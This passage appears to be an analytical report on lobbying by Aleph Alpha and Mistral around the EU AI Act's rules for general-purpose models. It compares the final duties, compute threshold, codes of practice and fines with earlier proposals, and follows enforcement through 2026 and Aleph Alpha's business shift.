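Katzemich and colleagues write that Aleph Alpha and Mistral used their privileged access to free themselves from requirements in time. The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups' lobbying "tipped the scales". In a joint statement on 12 March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and their French partner, the Observatoire des Multinationales, blamed one-sided corporate influence for the rules largely exempting general-purpose AI.

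For Germany, they infer this mainly from the number of meetings and the similarity between the company's demands and the government's policy. This justifies suspicion, but the same similarity would exist if ministers had listened mainly to France, Bitkom or Microsoft. Ministers could also have learned the company's arguments without a private meeting, because the head of the economy ministry's AI unit was present when Andrulis addressed the Bundestag committee in May.

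Corporate Europe Observatory's article contains no reply to the accusation from Aleph Alpha or the government. It does quote Andrulis, who thought "a lot of work" had improved the final text of the law near the end, but he did not say whose work. In the lobby register, Aleph Alpha says it talks to politicians to convey a practical view of technology and regulation. Wissing and Franziska Brantner defended the German position on its merits, but their arguments don't show where they got it.

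Aleph Alpha most likely strengthened a view the two ministries already leaned towards, and gave them a German company to defend. Without Aleph Alpha, the government would still have faced pressure from France, similar demands from industry associations and the FDP's wariness of regulation. The government might have settled for light binding duties instead of codes of conduct, but that is a guess. Drafts of the German position paper or officials' notes from the 12 meetings could show whether anyone changed the policy after hearing from the company.

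### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The tech journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies were already preparing the deal during the AI Act negotiations. He said many people involved had noticed that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

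According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Green members asked Commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to have the Commission examine Mistral's role, and raised possible breaches of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. It is not established whether Geese signed the request. Separately, the Commission said it would examine the partnership under competition law.

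The deal also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Developers of large models need enormous computing power, and according to Verfassungsblog (2024), Amazon, Google and Microsoft together control 67% of the cloud market. A small company like Mistral would have had good reason to work with one of them regardless of the AI Act. Aleph Alpha also had American partners, including Oracle for cloud services and Nvidia for hardware, but the Green members' request concerned only Mistral.

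## What the final law requires, compared with what each side wanted

The last trilogue on the AI Act began on 6 December 2023 and ended on 8 December with a provisional agreement. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The act entered into force on 1 August as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

The law contains binding duties for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, and sorts them into two tiers. The three governments had opposed both ideas in their non-paper. But the most demanding parts of Parliament's Article 28b now apply only to the most powerful models, and Aleph Alpha almost certainly had no such model in 2023.

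### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, sets four main duties. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- supply companies that build on the model with enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
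- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

None of these duties requires a developer to make a model safer. A company that learns from the documentation that a model is biased can't make the developer retrain it. The model card proposed in the non-paper would have had much the same effect, but under the Act, a developer who supplies no documentation breaks the law.

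The European Parliament described the transparency requirements as its own original proposal when it announced the deal in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This is accurate, but Parliament's Article 28b would also have required every provider to reduce foreseeable risks, check training data for bias and limit energy use. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the minimum standards "extremely toothless". He wanted all developers to meet rules on cybersecurity, illegal output and safety testing, and cited an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% as much as developing a fairly advanced model. At the Science Media Center's January 2024 briefing, he added that all that remained of the energy rules was a duty to provide information.

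Open-source developers have fewer duties. They don't need to supply the two kinds of documentation if they publish a model's weights (its learned parameters), architecture and information on its use under a free licence. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry told the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December that the government viewed it critically, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023).

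### Extra duties above the computing threshold

A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

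Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, look for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The risks include foreseeable harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the final law keeps part of Parliament's risk-reduction duty for this tier. Evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which the developer's own staff can do, although Hacker thought outsiders should take part.

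Whether a model is above the threshold can be estimated with a rule of thumb: multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

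6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about 24 times below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Luminous Supreme, the largest model Aleph Alpha offered in 2023, had about 70 billion parameters. A model of that size would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers typically used at the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is well above the threshold. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta made the weights available for download, but the open-source exception would not exempt Meta from the documentation duties, because the model is presumed to have systemic risk.

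Reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies had done it, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). One such training run could have used up all the money Aleph Alpha had raised by May 2023. Brantner told the committee that she knew of two models above the threshold, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Hacker wanted a threshold of 10^24, which would have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would still be below that threshold by a factor of 2.4, so even his stricter rule might not have applied to Aleph Alpha.

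### Codes, fines and the three texts compared

Providers in both tiers can use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Those that don't sign one must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. A board of member state representatives and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, assess whether a code covers the duties. The Commission can give a code general validity across the EU under Article 56. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules.

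This largely answers Hacker's objection to voluntary codes, because a developer that leaves the code of practice still has its legal duties.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate can also lead to a fine. Parliament's 2023 position set a lower maximum of 2% or €10 million for breaches of the foundation-model rules.

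| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All providers, including open-source developers | All developers, with no tiers; unclear whether they could opt out | All providers, with a partial exception for open source |
| Binding duties | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation and registration for all models | A model card, possibly without a duty in the Act itself | Documentation and copyright duties for all; risk reduction, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for systemic risk |
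| Outside testing | Independent experts named as one suitable method | None required; a card could include red-teaming results | No outside testers required; the Commission can evaluate models |
| Role of codes | No substitute for the legal duties | Replace duties in the law | One way to show compliance with the law |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | None at first; possible later for repeated, uncorrected breaches | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

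### Reactions and Germany's approval

The industry associations disagreed about the deal. Bitkom (2023) called it a showcase political success at the expense of business and society, and complained, correctly, that the EU would now regulate models as a technology, whatever their use. It also said that codes would cover only a small part of the requirements, but under the adopted text a provider can use a code to show compliance with all the main duties in Articles 53 and 55.

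The German AI Association welcomed the agreement. It thought the agreement largely followed Spain's recent proposals and was in some respects less strict than Parliament's position. It still objected to the computing threshold because developers were moving towards smaller models. The law also lists other criteria, such as the number of business users, but the association found many of them too vague for companies to plan around.

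Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise on 12 December. It said recent changes were likely to prevent overregulation in certain areas, but that the requirements for models remained demanding and undefined legal terms could hurt smaller providers. This reaction was much milder than Jonas Andrulis's objections to Article 28b in May.

Germany's approval was not yet certain. Volker Wissing told the Bundestag committee on 13 December that he wanted a European solution but did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market, and that the government would study the written text first. In late January, the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) was surprised that the government was still wavering. With European elections and a new Commission ahead, it feared that rejecting the Act would mean months of uncertainty for conventional companies that wanted to use AI. It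 criticised the Act's definition of AI and its treatment of public surveillance, but did not mention foundation models.

The government gave up its reservations at the end of January, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

### Did the three governments succeed?

Hacker said at the January briefing that the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy had very probably failed. In March, Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners concluded nearly the opposite, writing that the rules largely exempted general-purpose AI.

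Hacker compared the law with having no binding rules for models, and by that measure the governments clearly lost, while Corporate Europe Observatory looked at how much the law spared developers. "Largely exempted" is too strong for a law that imposes four duties on most models and backs them with fines, but the law does not require most developers to test their models or reduce risks. Hacker's complaint about toothless minimum standards supports the watchdogs on that point.

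German politicians also disagreed about the result. Brantner told the committee that the rules on foundation models were very close to what Germany had proposed. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry said the three governments' initiative had led to lighter regulation of the models than Parliament had planned. Reinhard Brandl, of the opposition CDU/CSU, thought that most of the three governments' paper had not made it into the result. His colleague Thomas Jarzombek called the deal the "worst of both worlds", partly because of the bureaucracy it would create for foundation models.

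Brantner said Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the law, only to have smaller ones follow codes, but the non-paper had not distinguished between models by size. She also welcomed the transparency duties because small companies with high-risk products need information about the models they use, which had been one of the arguments for Article 28b.

Spain's draft of 5 November is a better baseline than Parliament's text for measuring what the non-paper achieved, because Parliament's negotiators had already moved away from their text in October, before the three governments intervened. The final law is close to Spain's draft, and its main omission is the audits of the most powerful models. The non-paper may have helped remove those audits, but most of the reduction in Article 28b's requirements had happened before it appeared.

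The final law regulates foundation models, which the German government had opposed, but it places fairly light duties on a developer of Aleph Alpha's size, which would probably have had them anyway. Geese had opposed self-regulation, and on that point the law is closer to her position than to her government's.

### Enforcement since 2025

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Hacker had criticized the longer deadline for favouring companies that entered the market first.

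The code of practice came out in July 2025, about two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the company would sign the transparency and copyright chapters but not the safety chapter, which covers systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the code to prove compliance with the duties in that chapter. Opting out of the safety chapter does not disadvantage Aleph Alpha as long as it has no model in the upper tier.

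By then, Aleph Alpha had changed its tone. It wrote in *A Signature and a Stance* that "progress does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them". The company had helped draft the code at the AI Office's invitation, and it praised the code for adjusting obligations to a provider's size and creating legal certainty. Andrulis had complained in 2023 that Parliament's draft failed to do either of these things.

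For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the model rules. This resembled the observation period in the non-paper, but the Act set its end date in advance. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The first formal requests for information came on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

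The Digital Omnibus, which Geese opposed when the Commission proposed it, left these duties almost unchanged. Parliament approved the part on AI in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The law firm Cooley describes the changes as targeted, with later deadlines for high-risk systems and some new bans. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendments to the four general duties, the computing threshold or the fines for model providers.

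The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In 2023, critics of the non-paper had worried that companies building on models would carry the whole burden. Under the new deadlines, however, makers of high-risk products have extra time, while model developers already face enforcement.

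### Aleph Alpha's change of business

By the time the AI Act's duties for models applied, Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to compete with developers of the most advanced models. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough as a business model. Bertuzzi described the company's new business as AI products for companies, including fine-tuning, the further training of models built by others. In 2026, Aleph Alpha merged with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

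The Act is unlikely to have been the main cause of this change. In September 2024, its duties for models were still almost a year from taking effect, and the expensive ones would not have applied to a model like Luminous. Rules can do damage before they apply, as Andrulis had warned in 2023, but in 2024 he gave commercial reasons for the change. These fit the funding gap between Aleph Alpha and its American rivals, which lighter regulation could not have closed.

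The German government wanted AI developed in Europe, but sparing Aleph Alpha some paperwork did not keep it competing to build the largest models or keep it independent. This weakens the case for writing the rules around a national developer. A defender of the policy could fairly reply that Berlin was protecting the chance that some European developer would succeed, and that one company's failure is little evidence against that. But this argument supports light duties for small developers in general, which the tiered approach already offered.

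Aleph Alpha's interests changed along with its business. A company that fine-tunes other developers' models needs to know how they work, and Article 53 requires those developers to supply the information. Under the European Commission's guidance, fine-tuning a model does not automatically make a company responsible for all of a model provider's duties. In 2023, Andrulis objected to the technical documentation that Parliament wanted from model developers, but two years later his company listed transparency towards "downstream providers" and "modifiers" among the things it valued in the code.
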